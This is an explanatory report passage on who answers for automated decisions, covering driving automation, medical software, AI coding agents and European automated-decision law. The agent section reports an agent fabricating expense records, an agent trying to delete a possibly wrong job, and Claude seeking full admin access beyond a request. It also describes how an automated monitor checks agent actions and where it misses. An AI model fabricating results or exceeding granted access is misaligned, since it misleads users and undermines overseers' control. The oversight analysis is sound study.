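In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the pattern that Vasquez's lawyer described. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a person working with a complex automated system can likewise absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers. She defined a moral crumple zone as a case in which people wrongly assign responsibility to someone who had only limited control over the system.

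One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank that stayed full. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters.

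Elish thought that some accidents with machines do not follow this pattern. In the Therac-25 case, the technicians could not tell that the machine was giving overdoses, and the public learned of the accidents nearly two years after the first one, when investigators had already blamed the manufacturer. She expected crumple zones to form soon after highly publicised accidents, while journalists and officials are still looking for an explanation. The Tempe crash fits this part of her account. Within about a week, the city's police chief told a newspaper that Uber would probably not be at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver.

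The Tempe crash fits her definition less well, because Vasquez had enough control to deserve some of the blame. The operators at Three Mile Island were trying to do their jobs with misleading information, while Vasquez had a clear view, a working brake pedal and enough time, and she broke a rule meant to prevent this kind of accident.

But Vasquez did not have enough control to deserve all of the blame. A court could have convicted her and still asked why Uber relied on one person to stay alert for hours at a task that people are known to do badly. Elish's idea works better as a description of how the criminal case ended than as a defence of Vasquez. If she had been watching and had braked, Uber would probably have logged the intervention with its others, and the faults in the software would have remained until an engineer noticed them or another driver looked away.

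### A jury divides the fault

Prosecutors have also charged ordinary motorists who were using driver-assistance software. In 2022 a California driver faced manslaughter charges after his Tesla, running on Autopilot, went through a red light and killed two people. Autopilot can steer and control speed, but the driver must supervise it constantly. In Florida, a civil jury examined Tesla's role in a similar crash.

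In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car crossed an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides's family, who then took Tesla to trial.

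Tesla blamed the driver, saying that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Blaming the driver had worked before, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. But Benavides and Angulo were bystanders who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot. Their lawyers argued that the system was defective because it failed to recognise the parked vehicle and brake, and that Tesla had exaggerated what Autopilot could do, which encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. Tesla had said in one video that the person in the driver's seat was there only "for legal reasons".

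In August 2025 the jury found that both the defect and McGee's negligence had caused the harm, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies that the jury valued the total harm at about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the company had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

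The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek. That limit would reduce them to about $128 million. The states argue that excessive punitive damages discourage innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, also filed a brief supporting Tesla and still listed the appeal as pending in August 2026.

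The jury assigned the distracted driver twice as much fault as Tesla, but still held the company liable for its design and marketing. Vasquez's case produced no comparable judgment about Uber. But the Florida verdict came more than six years after the crash, and only because the plaintiffs were willing to go to trial. It also gives Tesla drivers little guidance on how closely they must watch the road, since another jury could divide the fault differently.

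### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Some engineers concluded that nobody should have to monitor the software. Elish notes that Google changed the direction of its self-driving car programme after deciding that it could not reasonably expect a car to hand control back to a person in unexpected situations. Similarly, under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it, ready to intervene immediately. Uber's test car would not have qualified, nor would a car that needs its driver to supervise Autopilot.

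For each type of vehicle the government authorises, one company, which will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer, becomes the "authorised self-driving entity" and is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The government must be satisfied that the company has a good reputation, enough money and the ability to do the job. Regulators can fine it, order it to fix a problem, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it should disclose, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

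The person in the driver's seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the system is engaged, she is immune from prosecution for offences that arise from how the car drives, such as speeding or running a red light. She keeps other duties, including making sure the car is insured. She must also stay fit to drive, because the car may signal her to take over within a set period. If she does not take over in time, the immunity ends. For vehicles that carry nobody able to take over, such as driverless taxis, a separate licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the journey.

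The request to take over could recreate Vasquez's problem in a milder form. A user-in-charge may lawfully be watching a film when the request arrives, and she then has to understand the traffic around her before she can drive safely. She does get a warning, whereas Vasquez had none until a fifth of a second before the impact. Whether it is fair to hold the user responsible depends on how much warning she gets and whether the car can stop safely if she does not respond.

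A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation for victims. The insurer of a self-driving car pays the injured person first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A victim in Angulo's position would not need to prove that the software was defective before receiving compensation.

The 2024 act takes effect in stages. In June 2025 the government said companies could run small pilots of self-driving taxis and bus-like services from spring 2026, and that it planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. On that timetable, private motorists cannot yet rely on the immunity.

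### Software that a doctor can check

American law regulates medical software partly according to whether a clinician can check its reasoning. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises health professionals does not count as a medical device, so its maker does not need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions, the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software. MYCIN, which could display the rules behind its advice, might have met that condition. Software that analyses medical images counts as a device even if a professional can review its reasoning, and so does software that diagnoses patients without a clinician.

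The law treats a doctor's ability to check the software as a reason for the FDA not to check it first. But the maker can meet this condition by showing the software's reasons, even if doctors don't read them.

### An eye test without an eye doctor

In April 2018, less than a month after the Tempe crash, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first device to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. The software decides whether the result is positive, but it does not treat the patient.

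The FDA had evidence of how the software performed on its own from a trial of 900 patients at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it. About one in eight patients with that level of disease would therefore get a reassuring result, and nobody at the clinic would normally be able to spot the mistake. But many people with diabetes never see an eye specialist, and a test at their usual clinic may find disease that would otherwise go unnoticed.

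A family doctor who orders this test is hard to blame for a wrong result, because she usually isn't trained to read the photographs. The device's inventor, the ophthalmologist Michael Abràmoff, argued that the developer should accept liability for the software's errors, and his company took out malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of American doctors, adopted a similar position in 2019 for software that diagnoses without a doctor. The doctor is still responsible for acting on the result, so she is at fault if the software recommends a specialist and she forgets to refer the patient.

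### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah went further in January 2026, when it announced a trial in which software renews prescriptions. A company called Doctronic runs the trial under an agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can relax state rules for companies that want to test AI. The software can renew about 190 common medicines for patients who already take them, but it cannot start a new prescription or renew controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers. The patient answers questions about her health, and the software either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor.

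Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software can issue others in that class without prior approval. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the software then moves from level 5, where a person must approve each action, to level 7 or higher. This trial period resembles Ben Green's proposal that agencies test an arrangement before relying on it. However, 250 cases may be too few to reveal a rare but dangerous mistake. If the software wrongly renewed one prescription in 1,000, the first 250 would have about a 78% chance of containing no errors.

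Doctronic also gave the state a comparison in which its software's treatment plans matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. The figure does not show who was right in the other four cases or how serious the differences were. Urgent care is also a different task from renewals, where the main danger is that a patient's condition has changed since a doctor last saw her. A patient with failing kidneys, for example, may need a lower dose of a medicine that she has taken safely for years.

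Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers the software's decisions. An injured patient can seek compensation under the policy without having to show that a particular doctor was careless, but she still has no one who examined her case and can explain the renewal. If a doctor renewed the same prescription carelessly, the state's licensing board could question him and suspend his licence. With the software, the state would have to question the company, and the comparable penalty would be to end the trial.

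## Software agents and the decline of step-by-step human approval, 2023 to 2026

Doctronic's software in Utah can only renew a prescription or pass the case to a doctor. An AI agent has far more freedom. A user can ask the same agent to repair a program one day and chase unpaid invoices the next, and it works out the steps itself. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, at first had its programming agent, Claude Code, ask for the user's approval before every command and file change. In August 2026 the company dropped this default for individuals and small teams after finding that users approved almost everything.

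### From answering to acting

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. On its own, it can generate instructions for fixing a fault in a program, but a programmer has to make the change, run the program and type in any error message. This is roughly level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where a person carries out what the computer suggests.

In 2023, OpenAI and other developers began connecting their models to other programs, known as tools, which can search files, run commands or send emails. The model still produces only text, but that text can now include requests to use a tool. An ordinary program reads each request, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then generates its next step, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer or a person stops the process.

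The loop lets an agent recover from errors that would have halted an older program. If a command fails, the error message is added to the text, and the model can try something else. The loop also has a natural place for human supervision. After the model requests a tool, the surrounding program can display an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse the step before it runs. With an approval prompt before every step, an agent works at level 5.

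### One repair, step by step

In the earlier example, a shop's refund software counted 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date. A programmer there might ask Claude Code to correct the rule and make sure the program passes its tests. The table shows how the repair would proceed under the original settings and under the newer "auto mode". Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the original settings, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the rules for auto mode.

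| Step the agent chooses | Original default | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Search the project for the date rule and read the file | Runs at once | Runs at once |
| Change the rule | Asks the programmer | Runs at once, because she can review and undo changes inside the project |
| Run the tests, one of which fails because an order has no delivery date yet | Asks the programmer | A second AI model checks the command first |
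| Change the rule to allow for missing dates | Asks the programmer | Runs at once |
| Run the tests again, this time successfully | Asks the programmer | The second model checks the command first |
| Put the new version on the shop's live website | Asks the programmer | The second model should block this, because she did not ask for it |

Under the original default, this small repair produces five prompts. The first four are for harmless steps. The fifth deserves careful thought, because a faulty rule on the live website could affect customers before anyone noticed. But by the time it appears, the programmer has clicked "approve" four times in a row. On a large job she might see hundreds of prompts in a day.

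### A goal instead of a procedure

Robodebt applied one procedure to everybody, so anyone who examined the averaging rule could work out how it would treat a casual worker. An agent's user supplies a goal and the model picks the method, which may differ between two attempts at the same task, so there is no complete list of steps to inspect beforehand. Kleppe, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission?*, contrast agents with the "co-pilot" software that many companies already used, which responds to a person's instructions one at a time.

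An agent that picks its own method can also misread the goal or cheat to reach it. Kleppe and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers asked an agent to turn expense receipts into a spreadsheet. When it could not process the receipts, it invented plausible records, including restaurant names. In another case, from Anthropic's internal log of incidents, a user wrote "cancel my job", meaning a task running on shared computers. The agent looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to a colleague. An older program would have stopped and reported that the job number was missing.

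### How much freedom users give

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how people used agents in late 2025 and early 2026. In Claude Code, the agent typically worked for about 45 seconds after an instruction before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The longest one in a thousand of these runs went from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The increase was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that users' growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed.

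Users also relied less on approval prompts as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. However, experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

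That is plausible, but people interrupt an agent for many reasons. The most common, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A user can interrupt for either reason without having noticed anything dangerous.

The study also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, but the real share was probably lower because the Claude model that classified the actions sometimes detected a person where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as emailing a customer, appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those in the most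 complex.

Almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are unusually easy to find because a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. The figures may therefore be a poor guide to how people will supervise agents in law or medicine, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

### Approving almost everything

By August 2026, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But when the agent presented a plan and asked for approval before starting, users rejected it 39% of the time.

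The 97% figure does not prove that users were careless, because most commands are safe and a programmer who read every one closely might still approve nearly all of them. A user may also reject a safe plan because she wanted something else. But a plan is easier to judge than a prompt because it appears once, in ordinary language, when the user is thinking about what she wants. A prompt interrupts her with a line of code whose purpose may be clear only to someone who has followed the preceding steps.

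Many users had found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from a command line had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed all permission checks. Without an automated check, these users would often have had no check at all.

Companies also had a commercial reason to drop the prompts, because an agent cannot work overnight if it stops every few minutes to wait for a click. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) writes that human review becomes "the bottleneck" when sessions last for hours or several run at once. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at its business customers submitted about 25% more code changes, although the people who chose the mode may already have been more productive. The economic incentives that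 had worried Moor now discouraged people from checking what an agent was about to do.

### A machine that checks a machine

Anthropic introduced auto mode as a trial in March 2026. In this mode, a second AI model does much of the approving that the user would otherwise do. It checks most actions before the agent takes them, except for reading files and editing files inside the project. It compares each action with the user's request and with a list of forbidden kinds of action, such as mass deletion of stored data.

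The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken justification could not influence the check. The model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons at greater length only about the actions it flagged. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

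When auto mode was new, Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary actions from its own employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. It also missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases the company had assembled in which an agent tried to do something harmful that went beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

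A user has an advantage in such cases because she knows what she meant, much as Allegheny County's hotline staff had information that their software lacked. But she can use that knowledge only if she reads the prompt.

### The planted command

To find out how well users read approval prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

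Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts, while auto mode performed equally well throughout.

Anthropic also reports how the two kinds of review overlapped, from which the full results follow:

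| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring a tester's approval as well as the automated check would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937, because the testers missed nearly everything that the check missed.

The result fits earlier research on automation bias, but it probably does not give the exact rate at which programmers miss dangerous commands at work. The testers were not risking their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic does not explain how it chose when to plant the command. If the timing was not random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start, and fatigue would account for only part of the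 decline.

The study also tested people who had settled into a routine of approving prompts. No group saw prompts only for unusual or risky steps, so the study cannot show how well people would review a few important decisions. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when customers let it run longer. Even so, it is hard to attribute a gap as wide as that between 13.6% and 89% to details of the study's design.

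Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions included a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting records from a live database. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose the mode themselves, and their choice may have depended on the kind of work they were doing.

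### The new default

On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's plans for individuals and teams. Large organisations could still choose whether to turn it on, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. In an update dated 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps the next week for individuals and teams. Users can return to manual approval, and administrators can set a different default or disable auto mode. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, also has an automatic review mode.

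Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This is sensible advice, but to follow it, users must recognise in advance which tasks might lead to such a change. The programmer at the shop may not think of a two-line correction to a date rule as high-stakes, and she no longer sees a prompt before the agent publishes it.

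When auto mode first appeared, Willison (2026), the programmer who investigated the maxim's origins, wrote that he trusted it much less than a sandbox. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits which files an agent can open and which network connections it can make. It applies the same limits every time, whereas a model that evaluates each action may make mistakes. However, the limits can also block useful actions, such as publishing a correction to the live website, and Anthropic points out that somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new task.

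By August, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the automated check was better than constantly asking people to approve steps. He noted that it had still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims that it could resist deliberate attacks. He planned to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. His approach and Anthropic's both assume that frequent human approval does not work.

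### What people still decide

In auto mode, one machine approves another machine's steps. Sheridan and Verplank's scale has no level for this, because it describes a single computer and a single person. For the user, most steps have moved from level 5, which requires her approval, to level 7, at which the computer acts and tells her afterwards.

People still make most decisions about what the agent should do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, before the default changed. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. The agent took about ten actions for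 each instruction.

The agent already makes about 30% of the planning decisions, and some decisions about method have serious consequences. Both facts weaken the argument that these users comply with the maxim because the planning decisions are the management decisions and the agent, like an employee, only chooses its tools. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up access that would let someone view billing information but not change it. Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode stopped it. The employee had made the planning decision correctly, and the danger came entirely from how Claude tried to carry it out.

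The original prompts were supposed to catch mistakes of this kind, and they also meant that a person had agreed to every step. They were bad at catching mistakes, and the agreement was only a formality, since a user who approves her sixtieth command without reading it cannot explain why she allowed it. The automated check is much better at catching mistakes but, like the agent, cannot be held accountable. If the agent does damage, the people accountable are those who set its goal, gave it access to particular systems, chose the approval mode or accepted the finished work.

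As at Knight Capital, people can answer for the controls around the software but not for each step it takes, so reviewing plans and results matters more. Users seem to take plans seriously, judging by how many they reject. There is less reason to be confident that they review results carefully. A programmer who returns in the morning to code written overnight may skim it just as she once clicked through approval prompts, and Anthropic's figures do not measure how carefully people read the work they accept. Reviewing results also comes too late to stop an email that has already reached a customer.

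The quality of the review also depends on the reviewer's knowledge. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, agents took about 12 actions per instruction from people with expert knowledge of the task, compared with five per instruction from novices. The people who delegated most per instruction were therefore often those best able to judge the outcome. That could change as companies give agents to staff who have never done the work.

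### How many companies let AI decide

Surveys show that businesses have adopted agents faster than they have given AI the authority to make decisions. *The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* (Ransbotham, Kiron and colleagues, 2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,102 people in 116 countries. About 35% said their organisations had adopted agents, but only 10% agreed that AI systems there had decision-making authority, and 35% expected AI to have it within three years.

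Other surveys from 2025 found similar caution. The research firm Gartner (2025) found that only 15% of 360 managers responsible for business software were considering, testing or using agents that needed no human oversight. Fortune (2025) reports that 6% of 603 business and technology leaders surveyed in July fully trusted agents to run core processes on their own. The survey's sponsors, two companies that sell automation and computing services, had little reason to want such a low figure.

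Large companies have since expanded their use of agents. For *The state of AI in 2026*, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,719 people on behalf of the consulting firm McKinsey. At organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% of respondents said they had moved beyond trials and were using agents more widely, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. In a survey that Gartner (2026) published in April, 27% of chief executives expected their organisations to operate mainly without human intervention by the end of 2028. Such forecasts reflect what executives intend or hope for. The surveys also asked different people different questions, so their figures do not form a single trend.

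Many British financial firms use software agents, but few give them much authority. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a survey that the bank conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), 80% of the firms had deployed agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Fewer than one in ten expected agents to carry out trades within the next year. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and their answers were self-reported.

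JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and the investment firms Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself, according to the same report. Financial firms have let software execute trades for decades, as Knight did, so the restriction applies to choosing what to buy and sell. These firms follow the maxim more closely than most programmers now do. How much the restriction protects them depends on the people who make the final choice. A trader who questions an AI model's proposals and sometimes rejects them is reviewing them as Claude Code's users review plans. If she approves dozens of proposals an hour, she may catch no more mistakes than Anthropic's testers did, though her firm can still report that its AI has little autonomy.

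## Laws that still require a human to decide, 1978 to 2026

The financial firms that keep trading decisions away from AI chose to do so, but the law requires a person to make some other decisions. France passed such a law in January 1978, a year before the date on the IBM page, and the newest European one protects drivers and delivery riders who find work through an app. These laws differ in which decisions they cover and in how much a person must do for a decision to count as human.

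### France's 1978 data law

In the 1970s a news report revealed that the French government planned to link its files on every citizen through a single identifying number. The scandal over the project, called SAFARI, led to a general law on personal data. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, explains that early German data laws had not dealt with automated decisions. The French government's draft law banned such decisions only in courts and public administration, and parliament extended the ban to private companies.

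The final text, in the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), sets stricter rules for courts than for anyone else. A court decision that involves judging someone's behaviour may not be based on an automated profile of that person. When an agency or company makes such a decision, the profile may not be the *sole* basis. Because the rule for courts omits the word "sole", Djeffal reads it as banning even software that only advises the judge, which the maxim would have allowed. The law also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

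French lawmakers had heard about "crime coefficients" in the United States and were worried more about future systems than about any then in use. They accepted that human judges make mistakes, but they feared a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". The maxim is based on the idea that a computer can't be held accountable for a decision, whereas the French worried that people who could be held accountable would stop taking responsibility.

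The rule for courts remained through later revisions of the law. After a 2016 act opened French court decisions to the public, the justice ministry cited the rule in a written answer to the Assemblée nationale about automated tools that would reuse the decisions. But the 1978 wording covers only profiles of a person's character or behaviour. Robodebt averaged people's wages and did not profile anyone, so this rule would probably not have stopped it.

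### The 1995 directive

Very few countries copied the French rule until 1995, when the European Union adopted a data protection directive that required each member state to pass national laws achieving its aims. In explaining the proposal, the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, warned that institutions might judge people by their "data shadow" without giving them any part in the decision. It also warned that officials might give too much weight to a computer's answer because it looked objective, which is close to what psychologists were beginning to call automation bias.

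Article 15 of the directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, identified four conditions for this right. Someone or something had to make a decision, the decision had to have legal or other significant effects on the person, it had to rest solely on automated processing, and the data had to be used to evaluate something personal, such as her creditworthiness or performance at work.

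The directive made an exception for contracts. According to the text published by Better Regulation, software could decide whether to enter into a contract if the person received what she had asked for, or if suitable measures protected her interests. In the 1990s, Countrywide let software approve mortgages but allowed only people to refuse them, which would have fitted this exception.

Member states could comply with Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive by letting people object to decisions made by software. Until someone objected, a company could leave the decision to its software. Even a successful objection did not guarantee a different result. Bygrave thought the company would only have to critically review the criteria its software had used, and could then keep them.

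### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies throughout the EU without separate national laws. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Unlike the directive, it also covers decisions that do not evaluate something personal, so a calculation like Robodebt's could now fall under it.

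Bygrave pointed out that the word "solely", read strictly, would make the rule useless, since people write every program and no decision is wholly automatic. He proposed asking whether any person had a real influence on the outcome. By this test, if an employee signs a decision that software has produced and nobody has actively assessed it, the decision is still solely automated. European data regulators took a similar view in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). Human involvement counts only if the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the decision and does more than make a token gesture. On this reading, the nominal review common in benefits offices does not take a decision outside Article 22.

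A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or duties, as when an agency cancels a benefit. The GDPR's introductory text gives two examples of decisions with a similarly significant effect, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without any human intervention. Advertising usually doesn't affect people enough to qualify. The Commission thought in the 1990s that sending a brochure to a computer-selected list of people did not affect them significantly, but Bygrave argued that a website might significantly affect visitors if it charged some more than others.

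Article 22 has three exceptions. Software may decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

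Under the exceptions, software often decides first, and a person becomes involved only if the customer complains. This is level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, with a right of appeal. Customers who complain get a person who must listen to them, but the arrangement does little for people who never learn that they can complain, or who have moved house and never receive the decision.

The EU has a separate directive for police and criminal justice. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises such decisions and guarantees at least the right to human intervention. This is far weaker than the French rule for courts, because it lets police use a profile as long as an officer makes the decision.

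### When a credit score is the decision

A German lender refused someone a loan after receiving an unfavourable score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When the applicant asked about the score, SCHUFA described its method in general terms, treated the details as a trade secret, and maintained that the decision was the lender's. The lender could hardly explain a score that it had not calculated and did not understand. If SCHUFA's position was right, the applicant could not get a full explanation of the score from either company.

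The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected this division in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). It ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had reported that lenders refused almost every consumer loan application when the applicant had a poor score. The judges reasoned that companies could otherwise escape Article 22 by splitting the scoring and the lending decision between them. They also read the article as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone objects, which settled in the customer's favour a question the 1995 directive had left open.

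Under the judgment, the score's actual influence matters more than who signs the refusal letter. A program that formally only recommends, at level 3 of the scale, can still legally count as making the decision if the lender nearly always follows it. But the court did not specify how much reliance is too much. A lender that refuses 99% of applicants with a poor score clearly relies on it heavily, but one that refuses 60% of them after reading their bank statements is harder to classify.

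In a later case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), an Austrian customer had failed an automated credit check for a mobile phone contract that cost about €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the software had used her data to reach its result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation. American mortgage applicants who received a "caution" from Loan Prospector in the 1990s had no comparable way to examine that result.

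### Drivers dismissed by app

Uber and similar companies can cut off a driver's income by blocking the driver's account. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers whom Uber had accused of fraud and removed from its app. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court instead found that the human involvement had apparently been little more than "a purely symbolic act", partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

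In practice, the company had to prove that its reviews were real, since a driver who receives a message about "fraudulent activity" cannot know whether an employee spent an hour or two seconds on her file. In a related case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also applied Article 22 to deductions that software had made from drivers' earnings, so the article can cover penalties smaller than dismissal.

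Data regulators reached a similar result for a much larger group. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The French regulator, the CNIL, worked with its Dutch counterpart, which led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The authority found no human intervention when Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, or when it blocked drivers with low customer ratings, some permanently.

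Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. In one type of case, the software classified a driver's route as an unnecessary detour taken to raise the fare. Uber said that such suspensions were usually short and that it had never automated permanent removals. It called the fine disproportionate, noting that it had removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021, and said it would appeal.

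The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, came close to repeating the maxim when she said that "a computer should not make decisions on its own" with such major consequences. But her reason was the harm to drivers, who "from one moment to the next" had no income, rather than that computers cannot be held accountable. A rule based on harm can leave trivial decisions to software, but someone has to judge which decisions are trivial, and a suspension that Uber considers brief may cost a driver the week's rent.

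### Britain and the EU loosen the rule

Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, then rewrote Article 22, which covers automated individual decision-making, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. This puts into law what European regulators had said only in guidance, that a token signature does not count as meaningful involvement.

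British organisations now have less reason to avoid having their decisions classed as solely automated, because the law allows most such decisions. The old rule prohibited significant ones unless an exception applied, but the new rule generally allows them if the organisation tells the person affected about the decision, lets them comment on it and contest it, and provides human intervention when they ask. A lender that wants software to refuse loans, for example, no longer has to show that this is necessary for the contract. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

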